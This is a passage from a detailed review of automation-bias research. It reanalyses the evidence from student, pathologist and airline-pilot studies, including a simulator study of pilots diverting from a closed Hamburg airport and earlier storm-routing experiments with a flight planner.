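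The car and power plant studies also tested whether a preference for action over inaction could explain commission errors. In the simulator, the monitor typically recommended an action, while the gauges implied that students should do nothing or something else. A student with that preference would often have followed the monitor whether or not it was automated. Skitka therefore reversed the roles for half of the students, so that the gauges indicated a problem and the computer reported that all was well.

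In the power plant study, 61 students had to decide whether to shut down a reactor. More than two thirds of their choices were for shutting down, whether the computer or the gauges indicated trouble. On a scale where positive scores meant following the computer and negative scores meant following the gauges, the average was +0.36 when the computer recommended a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges pointed to one. The preference for shutting down was stronger when failing to act could have released radioactivity.

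The 69 students in the car study had to decide whether to stop after signs of engine trouble. In a safe neighbourhood, they tended to stop whether the warning came from the computer or the gauges. In a dangerous one, where stopping was itself risky, they no longer tended to stop.

A preference for action may therefore explain why students followed some of the false instructions in the simulator, and perhaps also explain some of the engine shutdowns. It would explain much less about a poor choice of diversion airport, because a crew that cannot land at Hamburg has to fly somewhere, and flying to Berlin is as much an action as flying to Hanover. So the share of people who obey a false instruction to press a button or shut down an engine may overstate how strongly a recommendation influences a choice between airports.

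### Experts at their own work

Results from students may not apply to professionals who know the task and care about the outcome. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, looked into why researchers disagree about automation bias among people who use AI to analyse data. They count nine studies that found it and four that did not, although their breakdown of the first group adds up to ten.

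Five of the ten studies that found automation bias used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two more used people with expert knowledge but gave them tasks outside their work, such as labelling medical articles by topic. The remaining three gave experts realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of automation bias. All four studies that found none also used experts on realistic tasks.

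Ziadeh and Knoche suspect that many participants had no reason to check the AI's advice properly. Online workers earn more by finishing quickly, while a doctor is accountable for a diagnosis. That is plausible, but the studies differed in other ways. Many of those that found automation bias asked for predictions, which are harder and may lead anyone to rely on advice. Seven studies of experts are also too few to settle the question, especially since a small study can easily miss a moderate effect.

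The airline pilots in the 1998 study were professionals trained to handle engine fires, yet virtually all of them acted on the false warning. Knowing the job was evidently not enough to protect them. Fire warnings may be a special case, since they call for a quick response and a crew that ignores a real fire can lose the aircraft, while ranking airports leaves more time for thought.

More evidence on experts comes from medicine, in the tumour-cell experiment that Jovchevski and colleagues cite as an example of strong automation bias. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) report it in *Stuck on Suggestions*. Pathologists judged 20 images alone, then judged the same images with the AI two weeks later. Like the students with the monitor, they did better overall with help, but in about 7 percent of the assisted estimates they gave up a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one. Rosbach and colleagues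 cite rates of 6 to 11 percent from earlier medical studies.

This 7 percent cannot be compared directly with the 65 percent of false instructions that students followed, so the two figures do not show that experts are far less prone to automation bias. The 65 percent is a share of the cases in which the automation was wrong, while the 7 percent is a share of all assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right and those where the pathologist had already been wrong alone. The rate would be higher if it counted only the cases in which bad advice could have spoiled a good judgement.

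The result may also be biased in the opposite direction, because some of the correct judgements might have changed without any advice. The pathologists did not repeat their estimates without the AI, and people who judge the same image twice often give different answers.

Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists with more professional experience relied less on the AI, as did those more confident in their unaided estimates. Time pressure did not make pathologists give up correct judgements more often, but when they did so under pressure, their answers were further from the truth. Experience seems to help, but trained people are still susceptible to wrong advice. The researchers cite a meta-analysis of medical studies in which such advice raised the risk of a wrong clinical judgement by 26 percent.

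*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at West Point with the general public. The cadets followed incorrect advice in 3.9 percent of cases and the public in 9.0 percent. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice, although that comparison partly depends on how often the advice was right. Cadets are still in training, so the difference is at best indirect evidence about experienced professionals.

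Pilots can also respond sensibly when instruments disagree. In a 2007 study that Mosier recounts, pilots diagnosing a problem took longer, looked at more information and double-checked more often when they found a contradiction. Under time pressure they searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and made less accurate diagnoses. The result qualifies the finding from the fire test, because it suggests that pilots investigate a conflict if they notice it and have time.

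The evidence makes it unlikely that working pilots would err as often as the students did, at least on a familiar task with time to think. It does not show how often they would err, or justify assuming that their expertise will enable them to catch whatever the automation gets wrong.

### Where the missing information was

In these experiments, the contrary evidence was on the other engine indicators, on the gauges and map, in the tissue image or in the written scenario. None of the experiments required participants to think of something that the display did not show, whereas the traffic at Hanover was not on any display.

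The students' omission errors are limited evidence about diversions. The monitor usually announced events, so its silence was some evidence that nothing had happened, whereas a recommender without traffic data is silent about traffic whether or not there is any. The share of pilots who forget traffic might therefore be lower than the 41 percent of events that the students missed.

There is an equally good reason to expect more. The students had practised responding to every kind of event and knew exactly which part of the screen to watch, so they could check with a glance if they suspected that the monitor had missed something. A pilot choosing an alternate airport has no such place to check for what the system missed.

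Skitka suggests presenting the non-automated information as prominently as the automated advice, so that people notice both. This remedy has the same limit, because a designer can enlarge a gauge or move it next to the warning only if the gauge exists. To learn what pilots do when no gauge shows a relevant factor, researchers have to leave that factor off the display and compare how many pilots think of it with and without a recommendation.

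## The simulator study of traffic at the alternate airport

In a 2024 study, Zhang and colleagues built a diversion aid without traffic data, tested four versions of it with 32 professional pilots, and closed Hamburg in the simulator while the pilots were on their way there. Six of the eight pilots whose version only recommended airports chose Hanover without considering how many other flights were heading there, compared with one of the eight whose version had no AI features. This is unusually direct evidence about what pilots overlook when an aid leaves a factor out. But the main comparison involves only 16 pilots, and the difference is smaller when measured by who thought about traffic instead of who avoided Hanover.

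### The pilots and the four versions

The pilots worked for four German airlines. Thirty were first officers and two were captains. Their median age was 31, and they had a median of 2,500 flight hours. Ten had never flown a diversion, and six had flown one.

Each pilot flew alone in a computer simulation of an Airbus A320, with a sidestick, a throttle and a tablet that displayed the aid. The tablet showed a map of the surrounding airports and a table with the runway, weather and facilities at each, the flight time to it and the fuel that would remain on arrival. Every version had this table, but they differed in what the software added:

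- No AI: the plain table, sorted by flight time, which pilots could open only after something had gone wrong.
- Recommendations: the same table, again only after something had gone wrong, but sorted by the aid's score, with up to three airports marked as recommended. Yellow and red highlights showed where an airport barely met a criterion or missed it, and pilots could edit the criteria.
- Continuous support: the table with highlights throughout the flight, adjusted once the pilot entered the type of emergency. This version recommended nothing and sorted the airports by flight time.
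- Both: highlights during normal flight, then recommendations in an emergency.

The "AI" was a hand-tuned scoring formula, not machine learning, but it used so many criteria that pilots could not easily tell why it ranked an airport first.

Eight pilots used each version. Zhang and colleagues do not explain how they assigned pilots to versions, but the four groups had similar experience, with median flight hours between 2,450 and 2,750.

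The pilots thought aloud during the flights and said where they would divert, but did not have to fly there. Beforehand, the researchers encouraged them to consider everything they would on a real flight, including whom they would contact. They also told the pilots that the AI did not account for anything missing from the table, but did not list what was missing. So the pilots who forgot about traffic had been warned that the aid had gaps.

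### An engine failure and a heart attack

Every pilot flew the same three scenarios in the same order. In one, a flight from Geneva to London, an engine failed during the climb. The aid recommended Paris Charles de Gaulle, and 30 of the 32 pilots chose it. Zhang and colleagues had designed this scenario so that the aid would do well and earn the pilots' trust.

In the second scenario, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe, and the aid recommended Casablanca. The researchers expected pilots to disagree with the recommendation, because four professional pilots in a focus group had said they would go to Faro in Portugal or return to Tenerife. In the study, 14 pilots said they would generally prefer Faro, but 31 of the 32 chose Casablanca, which was about ten minutes closer. The recommendation seems to have made no difference, since seven of the eight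 pilots without AI also chose Casablanca.

The same focus group had mentioned traffic at Hanover without prompting. But its forecast about Casablanca was wrong, which is a reason not to rely on that mention as evidence of what pilots do unaided. The eight pilots who flew without AI provide better evidence.

The researchers also timed the decisions. After the engine failure, pilots with AI decided faster on average than those without it, by 85 seconds with recommendations, 99 seconds with continuous support, and 119 seconds with both. The 85-second difference was significant only at the 10 percent level. After the heart attack, pilots with both features decided 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, a difference that was also significant only at the 10 percent level (p = 0.073).

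The study's timing method favours continuous support. The clock started when the pilot opened the aid or switched it to emergency mode, but pilots with continuous support had been free to study the table before that. Some had already settled on Casablanca in case something urgent happened. They therefore saved time partly by doing some of the work earlier, which may be useful in a cockpit but does not mean they needed less thought.

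### Hamburg closes

Zhang and colleagues based the Hamburg scenario on the experience of a pilot they had interviewed earlier. They do not date the event, but it resembles one from June 2018. According to DW's *Hamburg Airport reopens after blackout* (2018), a short circuit cut the airport's power at around 10 a.m. on a Sunday and stopped all flights for the rest of the day. Aircraft bound for Hamburg diverted to airports such as Hanover, 150 kilometres to the south.

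In the simulator, the aid ranked Hanover first and Düsseldorf third. It did not recommend Berlin, because the researchers had made Hanover look better by giving the airports along the route slightly unfavourable but manageable weather. The researchers told every pilot who mentioned traffic that Hanover was filling up, and only pilots who had not mentioned traffic chose Hanover.

| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Rejected Hanover, citing traffic | Rejected Hanover for other reasons only |
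|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No AI | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Recommendations | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuous support | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Both | 3 | 5 | 0 |

Seven of the eight pilots without AI went to Berlin, but none of those with recommendations alone did. The two pilots in that group who did not choose Hanover went to Düsseldorf and Frankfurt. The aid may therefore have influenced pilots by leaving Berlin off its list as well as by putting Hanover at the top.

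The four groups took about equally long to decide (p = 0.66) and nobody was short of time, so faster decisions do not explain why pilots with recommendations missed the traffic. All eight pilots with recommendations alone also came up with options of their own, mostly by asking what the company preferred or looking for airports they knew, so they did not simply accept the first airport on the list.

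### How strong is the difference between six and one?

Zhang and colleagues used Fisher's exact test to compare each AI version with the version without AI. The test suits small groups because it counts possible outcomes directly. If the version made no difference, the same seven of these 16 pilots would have chosen Hanover with either one. The test calculates how often chance would then put at least six of those seven in the group with recommendations.

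There are 11,440 ways to pick seven pilots out of 16. In 224 of them, six come from the group with recommendations and one from the group without AI (28 ways to pick the six, times eight ways to pick the one). In another eight, all seven come from the group with recommendations. The probability is therefore

$$p = \frac{\binom{8}{6}\binom{8}{1} + \binom{8}{7}\binom{8}{0}}{\binom{16}{7}} = \frac{224 + 8}{11{,}440} = \frac{232}{11{,}440} \approx 0.02$$

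The one-sided test counts only results in which recommendations made things worse, the direction Zhang and colleagues had predicted. Counting equally lopsided results in the other direction doubles the probability to 0.04, which is still below the usual threshold of 0.05.

A different choice by one pilot could have raised the one-sided probability above 0.05. It would have been 0.059 with five Hanover choices instead of six in the group with recommendations, or 0.066 with two instead of one in the group without AI. Zhang and colleagues ran three such tests, one for each AI version, without adjusting for the added chance of a false positive. The simplest adjustment multiplies the observed probability by three, which gives 0.06.

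The size of the effect is even less certain. Six out of eight is six times one out of eight, so the relative risk is 6, but its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.92 to 39.18. A relative risk of 1 would mean no effect, so the interval includes that possibility even though the test was significant. The calculation uses the logarithm of the ratio:

$$\ln 6 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{6} - \frac{1}{8} + \frac{1}{1} - \frac{1}{8}}$$

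This gives a range from −0.08 to 3.67 on the log scale, or 0.92 to 39.18 after converting back. The interval is so wide mainly because only one pilot without AI chose Hanover, which makes that term 1/1. One case is too few to estimate the normal rate well.

The interval and the test disagree mostly because a 95 percent interval leaves 2.5 percent at each end, while the one-sided test puts its whole 5 percent at one end. The 90 percent interval, which corresponds to the one-sided test, runs from about 1.2 to 29 and excludes 1. The 95 percent interval also relies on an approximation that works poorly with so few cases, whereas Fisher's test is exact. Recommendations probably led more pilots to Hanover, but these data are compatible with anything from a slight increase to a huge one.

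The other two comparisons were not significant. Pilots with continuous support chose Hanover four times as often as those without AI (p = 0.14), and those with both features chose it three times as often (p = 0.28). Because each group had eight pilots, these results do not show that either version was harmless.

### Avoiding Hanover and thinking about traffic

A pilot can avoid Hanover without considering traffic. Two of the pilots without AI preferred Berlin because it was closer, and did not mention traffic. They count as successes if the measure is how many pilots chose Hanover, but they may have left out the same factor as the pilots who went to Hanover.

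Without AI, five of eight pilots gave traffic as a reason against Hanover. Two did so with recommendations, three with continuous support and five with both. Zhang and colleagues list these reasons but do not test the differences, so the calculations that follow are not theirs. Fisher's one-sided test for five against two gives a probability of 0.16, meaning that a difference this large would arise by chance about once in six tries.

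The choice of measure also affects how much of the problem one can attribute to the aid. The formula introduced earlier, $(p_1 - p_0)/p_1$, estimates the share of omissions made with an aid that would not have happened without it. If the omission is choosing Hanover, $p_1$ is 6/8 and $p_0$ is 1/8, so the share is five in six. If the omission is failing to cite traffic, $p_0$ rises to 3/8 and the share falls to one half.

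Neither measure shows exactly which pilots considered traffic. A pilot may have considered it without citing it, especially if Berlin was so clearly closer that Hanover hardly needed discussion. If both of the pilots who preferred Berlin for its distance also considered traffic, the comparison becomes seven against two, and the probability returns to 0.02. Whether the effect on thinking about traffic is significant therefore depends on whether those two pilots considered it. Pilots who chose Hanover may also have considered traffic and dismissed it without saying so, which would make the aid look worse than it was.

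The strong result comes from one group of eight pilots and did not recur among the eight who had both features. They also saw a recommendation for Hanover, yet five of them cited traffic, as many as in the group without AI. Across all four groups, seven of the 16 pilots who saw recommendations cited traffic, compared with eight of the 16 who did not see them. The difference in Hanover choices was larger, at nine with recommendations and five without, but it was not significant either (p = 0.14).

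Zhang and colleagues point out that, in that group, two of the three pilots who ignored the recommendations thought of traffic, while none of the five who considered the recommended airports did. They connect this with backward reasoning, in which a person starts from a recommendation and checks whether there is any reason to reject it. The pattern is consistent with this explanation, but pilots who ignore a recommendation may be the kind who would have thought of traffic anyway.

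It also does not hold for the pilots with both features. At least six of them considered airports that the aid recommended, so at least three of the five who cited traffic must have looked at the recommendations first. Continuous support might have kept these pilots more alert. But Zhang and colleagues could not detect a difference in how the two groups reasoned about the recommendations, and the plans pilots had prepared during the flight were mostly for a quick landing, which Hamburg's closure did not require. Without a visible mechanism, chance remains a plausible explanation for why one group did better.

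### Other reasons why pilots may have chosen Hanover

The airline's wishes may have influenced some pilots, since Hanover was among the three airports it preferred. Pilots in every group could ask the company about its preferences, so the answer alone cannot explain why the groups differed. But it may have reinforced the recommendation, since a pilot who heard the company name Hanover and then saw it at the top of the list seemed to have two independent sources in its favour. A real operations centre with several aircraft heading for Hamburg might well have known that Hanover was filling up, so a pilot who asked the company and heard no warning had some reason to think Hanover could still take the flight. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many pilots in each group asked.

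The red highlights on slightly wet runways at Berlin and elsewhere are a more serious problem for the main comparison, because all three AI versions had them and the version without AI did not. Half of the pilots with continuous support chose Hanover, although their tablets did not recommend it. The sixfold difference therefore measures the combined effect of recommendations and highlights.

Comparing recommendations with continuous support comes closer to isolating the effect of the recommendation, since both versions had highlights. Six pilots chose Hanover with one version and four with the other, and the same one-sided test gives a probability of 0.30. This comparison still doesn't fully isolate the recommendation, because continuous support was also available before the emergency. The study did not include a version with recommendations but no highlights, which would have helped to separate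 their effects.

The fixed order of the scenarios may have increased the effect. By the time Hamburg closed, pilots with recommendations had twice seen the aid suggest an airport they were happy to choose. This is realistic, because a useful aid would be right most of the time, but it means the study measured pilots' behaviour after they had gained some trust in the aid. *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions* (Zhang, 2025), a doctoral thesis by the study's first author, reports a related online experiment in which 47 participants followed wrong AI advice more often as they worked through 50 short tasks. The simulator study had just three diversions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

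Airliners have two pilots, and either could bring up traffic. Based on the counts of pilots who cited traffic, suppose that a pilot has a 75 percent chance of not thinking of it with recommendations and a 37.5 percent chance without AI. If two pilots thought independently, both would miss it in 56 percent of crews with recommendations and 14 percent of crews without AI. Both rates are lower than for a single pilot, but the ratio between them rises from two to four. In practice, two pilots looking at the same tablet do not think independently, so a second pilot would probably help less than this.

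The simulator also had no real controller, dispatcher or radio traffic. On a real flight, a crew might hear other crews ask to divert to Hanover, or a controller might warn them about delays unprompted. These reminders would help crews with and without an aid, and the study cannot show how much of the difference between them would remain.

Nearly all the participants were first officers, but the captain makes the final decision on a real flight. Captains might have done better, since Rosbach and colleagues found that more experienced pathologists relied less on AI. The study had only two captains, one using recommendations and the other continuous support, which is too few to tell.

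### What pilots said about the aid

After the flights, Zhang and colleagues interviewed the pilots about the aid. Thirty of the 32 said its greatest benefit was a quick overview of information they would otherwise have had to collect from several places. Even the plain table provided this. The pilots disagreed about the recommendations. Seventeen found them helpful or wanted them, while 11 rejected them or saw no use for them. One pilot who had used both features worried about seeing the answer at once and thinking "if it says so, then we'll take Hanover".

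All the pilots accepted the highlights, which they found less patronising than recommendations. But seven stressed that the highlights had to make sense, and a red mark for a runway that was only slightly wet did not.

Seventeen pilots wanted to know exactly what the aid's figures covered. They asked whether the flight time included the approach, whether the fuel on arrival included the final reserve, and whether the stop margin allowed for a technical failure. Fewer asked how the aid weighted the criteria or why it recommended an airport. Many pilots therefore examined the aid's limits, but their questions were about figures on the screen, and a pilot could question every one of those figures without noticing that traffic was missing. One pilot suggested adding an empty column where pilots could enter factors the aid did not cover.

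In earlier interviews, Zhang and colleagues asked eight other pilots to imagine that the airport that looked best on the screen was unavailable because of a no-fly zone that was not in the system. The pilots disliked the idea of having to look for such gaps. One asked whether they would have to do it every time, and another said they would rather not use the system at all. But six of the eight said they would double-check its output, and five said they would make their own decision first.

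The simulator results suggest that these intentions are optimistic. Pilots may double-check by looking again at the factors on the screen and be satisfied when those are correct. They may also find it easier to say in an interview that they would decide independently than to do so with a ranked list in front of them.

### Later accounts and related studies

Zhang's thesis restates the Hamburg result as "strong overreliance" on recommendations and presents continuous support as a way to make pilots more likely to think beyond the aid's limits. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (Zhang and Reicherts, 2025) also says that continuous hints led to less overreliance than recommendations did. Neither adds new data on diversions.

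The claim about continuous support is stronger than the evidence. The published tests compare each AI version only with the version without AI. Comparing recommendations directly with continuous support gives the probability of 0.30 mentioned above, and comparing them with the version that had both features gives 0.16. Fewer pilots went to Hanover in the latter two groups than in the recommendation group, but differences of this size can easily arise by chance.

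The word "overreliance" also fits some groups better than others. In Zhang's thesis, it means accepting a wrong AI recommendation, but the continuous-support version made no recommendations. The four pilots who chose Hanover with that version may have been reacting to the red marks elsewhere, or may have made an ordinary choice of alternate. The one pilot who chose Hanover without AI had only the table to rely on and may also have made an ordinary choice.

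Zhang and Reicherts also describe a newer experiment with generative AI, in which participants invested in funds to suit a given investor. One tool recommended funds directly. The other first asked participants for their own plan and reasons, then pointed out further factors to consider. With the second tool, participants built slightly better-diversified portfolios and made fewer trades, but they were evenly split on which tool they preferred. The experiment suggests that the effect of recommendations is worth studying outside aviation. It does not replicate the Hamburg scenario, because the researchers did not hide a factor from the AI to see whether participants would notice.

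The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has studied related questions. In June 2025, it reported simulator tests of cockpit assistants with 14 airline pilots, and said that pilots wanted a system to prepare and display all the information needed for a diversion. This agrees with what Zhang and colleagues heard in their interviews. *Navigating Decisions in the Cockpit* (Djartov and Würfel, 2025) describes an advisory system for choosing an airport in an emergency. In January 2026, Schmitz and Buch published an online study, also part of DLR's NICo project, of how pilots select an alternate.

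Nobody appears to have repeated the Hamburg scenario itself. A replication would need more pilots than the original. If five in eight pilots truly think about traffic without AI and two in eight do with recommendations, researchers would need about 30 pilots in each of those two groups for an 80 percent chance of a significant result. They would also have to record whether every pilot considered traffic, including those who went to Berlin, and give both groups the same highlights.

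## Flight-planning studies of forecast uncertainty

The closest precedent for the Hamburg scenario is a study from thirty years earlier, *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for en-route flight planning*. Layton, Smith and McCoy gave 30 airline pilots a program that planned routes around storms but treated every forecast as fact, so it did not model forecast uncertainty. In one of four cases, the program suggested a route between two severe storms. Four of the ten pilots who were automatically given this suggestion accepted it, while one of the ten who had to draw their own routes chose the same route. The difference is in the same direction as the one Zhang and colleagues found at Hanover, and the groups were almost as small. But the older study shows in more detail how pilots came to accept a bad suggestion, and most of those who did had looked at an alternative first.

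### Three versions of a route planner

The pilots were changing their route to get past a storm, not diverting to another airport. One screen showed a map with the aircraft, the airways, the current weather and a forecast for one hour ahead. The other listed the legs of a route and compared arrival time and remaining fuel for up to four routes.

In the simplest version, pilots sketched a route by clicking on waypoints, and the computer filled in altitudes, times and fuel. In the second version, pilots could also set the most turbulence and precipitation they would accept and have the computer find the shortest route within those limits. The third version had the same tools but opened each case with an automatically suggested route, based on limits of no turbulence and no precipitation.

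Layton, Smith and McCoy randomly assigned ten pilots to each version. The pilots came from eight major airlines and had flown an average of 9,300 hours commercially, far more than the pilots in the Hamburg study. Experience had no apparent relationship to performance, though only a strong relationship would be detectable in groups of ten. After about an hour and a half of training, each pilot worked through the four cases in the same order while thinking aloud.

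The table shows how many of the ten pilots who used each version chose the computer's route or direction, and how many worked out more than one kind of route, such as one north and one south of the storm.

| Case | What pilots did | Sketching only | Routes on request | Automatic suggestion |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | Took the computer's northern route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 | Explored several kinds of route | 4 | 0 | 0 |
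| 2 | Went north, as the computer suggested | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| 2 | Explored several kinds of route | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | Took the computer's eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | Explored several kinds of route | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | Went north, as the computer suggested | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| 4 | Explored several kinds of route | 6 | 5 | 9 |

### How close to fly to a storm

In Case 1, a line of thunderstorms blocked the way from Portland to Northbrook, near Chicago. The storms reached 37,000 feet and the aircraft could climb only to 33,000, so the pilots had to fly around them. All 30 went north, but they differed in how much room they left from the storms.

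The difference between two pilots and nine in the first row of the table is statistically significant, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because many northern routes were possible, and pilots who had never seen the computer's route were unlikely to draw the same one. The six sketching pilots who stayed farther from the storm, and what they said while doing so, are better evidence.

At one waypoint, the route could either continue well north of the storm or turn towards the destination on a shorter leg that passed close to the forecast storm area. Pilots who were sketching the route had to choose the next waypoint themselves, so they zoomed in on this part of the map. They saw how close the shorter leg came to the storm and wondered what would happen if the forecast was wrong. One imagined what to do "if the system moved further north and the thunderstorms started to pop up".

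Of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer, 18 looked at the finished route on the national map, saw that it cleared the storm and accepted it. Half of the pilots with automatic suggestions never displayed the airways, so they probably judged only the route's general path.

Layton, Smith and McCoy acknowledge that, as designers, they had "unintentionally mimicked" the pilots who received the suggestions. They had predicted that automatic suggestions would make pilots think less about uncertainty, but had not realised that this applied to Case 1.

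Nobody made a serious mistake in Case 1. The computer's route and the wider ones were all reasonable, and two of the pilots who sketched routes wasted fuel by leaving the original route too late. The case shows that a computed route can stop pilots from thinking about uncertainty, but it doesn't show that this leads to bad decisions.

### A case where the planner helped

Case 2 was a flight from Oakland to Joliet, also near Chicago, with another line of storms in the way. The southern storm looked smaller, which made a southern detour tempting, but there were headwinds to the south and tailwinds to the north. Four of the ten sketching pilots went south, on routes that took about eight minutes longer and used about 3 percent more fuel.

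Three of the sketching pilots never opened the wind map, compared with seven of the ten who could request routes. Yet nine of those ten went north, as did all ten pilots with automatic suggestions. The computer thus protected pilots from the consequences of leaving out a factor, the opposite of what happened at Hanover.

The sketching pilots also explored more routes than the others in this case. Eight of them worked out both a northern and a southern route, compared with four of the pilots with automatic suggestions, but this did not make up for missing the wind.

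### A route between two storms

The researchers designed Case 3 so that the computer would give bad advice. Two minutes into a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the pilots saw thunderstorms scattered over a large area, with one reaching 43,000 feet directly on their route. They could go east or west, but both ways had problems.

When the limits were no turbulence and no precipitation, the computer suggested the eastern route, which ran through a gap between two large, severe storms. Summer thunderstorms in Texas change quickly, and these two could have grown together. When a pilot allowed light turbulence and light precipitation, the computer suggested going west. The stricter limits produced the more dangerous route because the computer checked them only against the forecast.

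A simple calculation, which is not from the study, shows what the planner left out. Let $p$ be the chance that the gap closes, $S$ the harm of flying into a storm and $T$ the harm of the turbulence on the western route. If time and fuel are ignored, the eastern route is better only if

$$pS < T, \quad \text{or} \quad p < \frac{T}{S}$$

If a pilot judges that flying into a storm is 50 times as bad as flying through the turbulence, the eastern route is worth taking only if the chance $p$ that the gap closes is below 2 percent. The planner in effect set $p$ to zero because the forecast showed an open gap, so it would rank the eastern route higher however dangerous the storms were.

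### How pilots talked themselves into the eastern route

Nine of the ten pilots with automatic suggestions explored several kinds of route, more than did so with either of the other versions. At least three of the four who accepted the bad eastern route had therefore worked out an alternative, so a failure to look further does not explain most of these choices.

This comparison may overstate how much the pilots with automatic suggestions explored. They began with an eastern route on the screen, so they probably had to add only a western one to count as having explored both, whereas sketching pilots had to draw two routes. Still, the pilots with automatic suggestions did use the planner to look for something better.

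Several of the participants produced a western route but rejected it solely because the forecast showed moderate turbulence at some altitudes over the last third of the flight. They saw no other plausible option, so they went back to the eastern route. They had not compared the two routes overall, and they showed no sign of considering that the forecast for the gap might be wrong.

One pilot compared the suggested route with the original one before he looked at the weather. He then sketched a western route, found moderate turbulence forecast up to 29,000 feet, rejected it and took the eastern route. Afterwards he said he would have preferred the western one. Another pilot, who had the version that suggested routes on request, also found moderate turbulence on his western route. He raised the altitude of the affected leg to avoid it and eventually chose to go west, accepting that he might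 have to change the route as the weather developed.

Layton, Smith and McCoy compare this way of choosing with "elimination by aspects", a strategy the psychologist Amos Tversky described in 1972. A person who uses it takes one criterion at a time and discards every option that fails it. This saves effort, but it can eliminate an option with a minor flaw and keep one with a much more serious flaw that the person has not yet considered.

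Pilots can make this mistake without a suggestion. The only sketching pilot who took the eastern route chose each waypoint by how far it kept him from the nearest storm. That led him east from Pueblo, Colorado, and each later choice took him closer to the gap. He never compared his route with a western one. He was also looking at the forecast when he planned the first part of the flight, although the current weather map showed no storms just south of Pueblo.

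This is why Layton, Smith and McCoy consider "overreliance" too shallow an explanation. The term, as used here, does describe pilots who made a worse decision by following the planner. But it also suggests that they trusted the computer blindly, when several had looked for an alternative and rejected it for a poor reason.

The pilots also knew enough to recognise the problem. In *Enroute Flight Planning*, an interim report on the experiment, Smith and McCoy (1991) write that the four pilots who had followed the automatic suggestion concluded in the debriefing that it was a very poor choice. The researchers had asked them to evaluate the full range of routes, including any they had not explored. This question prompted the overall comparison they had skipped and may also have hinted that something was wrong with their answer, but they did not need to learn anything new about thunderstorms to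 change their minds.

### How much four against one can show

The difference in Case 3 is too small to be conclusive. Fisher's exact test, applied as it was to the Hanover results, gives a one-sided probability of 0.15 for four pilots against one. The probability is also 0.15 if the two groups that could get a route from the computer are combined, which makes the comparison seven of 20 pilots against one of ten. Layton, Smith and McCoy do not report a test of this difference.

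In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a longer report on the same pilots, Smith, McCoy and colleagues nevertheless write that one design "caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor flight amendment". The ratio is correct, but "caused" is too strong. The 1994 paper similarly concludes that a design can "induce" 40 percent of pilots to choose a poor plan. But 10 percent chose it without any suggestion, so even if we take the counts at face value, the automatic version accounts for about 30 of those 40 percentage points.

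The interim report also gives different counts. With data from most of the pilots, Smith and McCoy reported that one of seven pilots who sketched routes, none of nine who could request routes, and four of ten who received automatic suggestions had chosen the eastern route. In the final count, three of the ten pilots who could request routes had chosen it. One additional pilot cannot raise the number from zero to three, so the researchers must have counted at least two of the others differently. The final paper does not explain the change.

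The final counts of three and four suggest that it made little difference whether pilots had asked for the computed route or received it unrequested. Case 1 supports this reading, since nine pilots in each group took the computer's route. The interim counts of zero and four had suggested that pilots could safely use a computed route if they had asked for it.

Not every pilot who avoided the gap chose well. One sketching pilot flew around the eastern side of the storms and used 24 percent more fuel than the more reasonable western route would have required. Two others made six attempts each before settling on a route, which could also have been a problem if time had been short.

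In Case 4, the automatic suggestion had no clear effect. An isolated storm near Dallas was moving slowly northeast, and the computer suggested passing north of it, which saved three minutes and about 2 percent of the fuel. Pilots normally pass such storms on the upwind side, which here meant going south. A third of the pilots in the study went south, including one who had asked for a suggestion, received the northern route, and then thought through how uncertain the forecast was. Case 4 had fewer possible routes than the other cases, which may have made it easier for pilots to judge the suggestion for themselves.

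### The same experiment with dispatchers

The researchers tested airline dispatchers over the same period as the pilots but reported on the two groups separately. In *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993) describe an identical experiment with 27 dispatchers. They studied when computer-generated plans influence dispatchers, for better or worse, and how those plans change their thinking.

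In their 1997 paper on brittleness, Smith and colleagues drew on data from 27 dispatchers and 30 pilots who used three designs of a flight-planning tool. These are evidently the same people as in the earlier reports, so the paper is a joint analysis rather than another replication. Smith and colleagues concluded that a poor recommendation from a brittle system, given early on, can strongly influence a person to make a poor decision.

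Case 1 gives good evidence that a computed route changes what pilots examine and how far they consider uncertainty. The evidence that it also leads them to worse decisions is weaker, because it comes mainly from Case 3, where the two extreme groups differ by three pilots. The dispatcher results make it less likely that the influence is limited to pilots, but the dispatchers used the same planner on the same cases, so any quirk of the Texas storms or of the planner's display would affect both pilots and dispatchers.

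### Missing data and missing calculation

According to Smith and colleagues, one cause of brittleness is the deliberate use of an oversimplified model because of cost, time or limited technology. Smith and McCoy give two examples in their interim report. A designer may build a planner that minimises fuel use and ignores the weather, or include the weather without knowing how to make the computer reason about uncertain forecasts.

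Traffic at Hanover resembles the first example, because the aid had no data on it. In the Texas case, the planner had the data but lacked a step in its calculation. The storms, the gap and the forecast were all on the screen, so a pilot could ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong. In Case 1, zooming in was enough to prompt several pilots to ask this. A closer look at the table of airports would not have prompted a pilot to ask about traffic at Hanover. Even a pilot who did ask might have got no answer, since dispatchers have sometimes had to plan without data on congestion.

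However, a missing calculation can be harder to notice than a missing column. A pilot can read a table's column headings and see that none of them concerns traffic, but the route planner appeared to have dealt with the weather. A pilot who asked for no turbulence and no precipitation received a route that met both limits, and the map did not show that the route was safe only if the forecast proved right.

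Adding data would also have helped less in Texas than at Hanover. A newer forecast might have moved the storms on the map, but the planner would have treated their new positions as equally certain. A diversion aid with traffic data could have the same weakness. Suppose it ranks Hanover using a count of the five aircraft already heading there, while the crews of twenty others are still deciding where to go. The aid treats that count as fixed even though it is about to change.

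## Why a recommendation narrows what pilots consider

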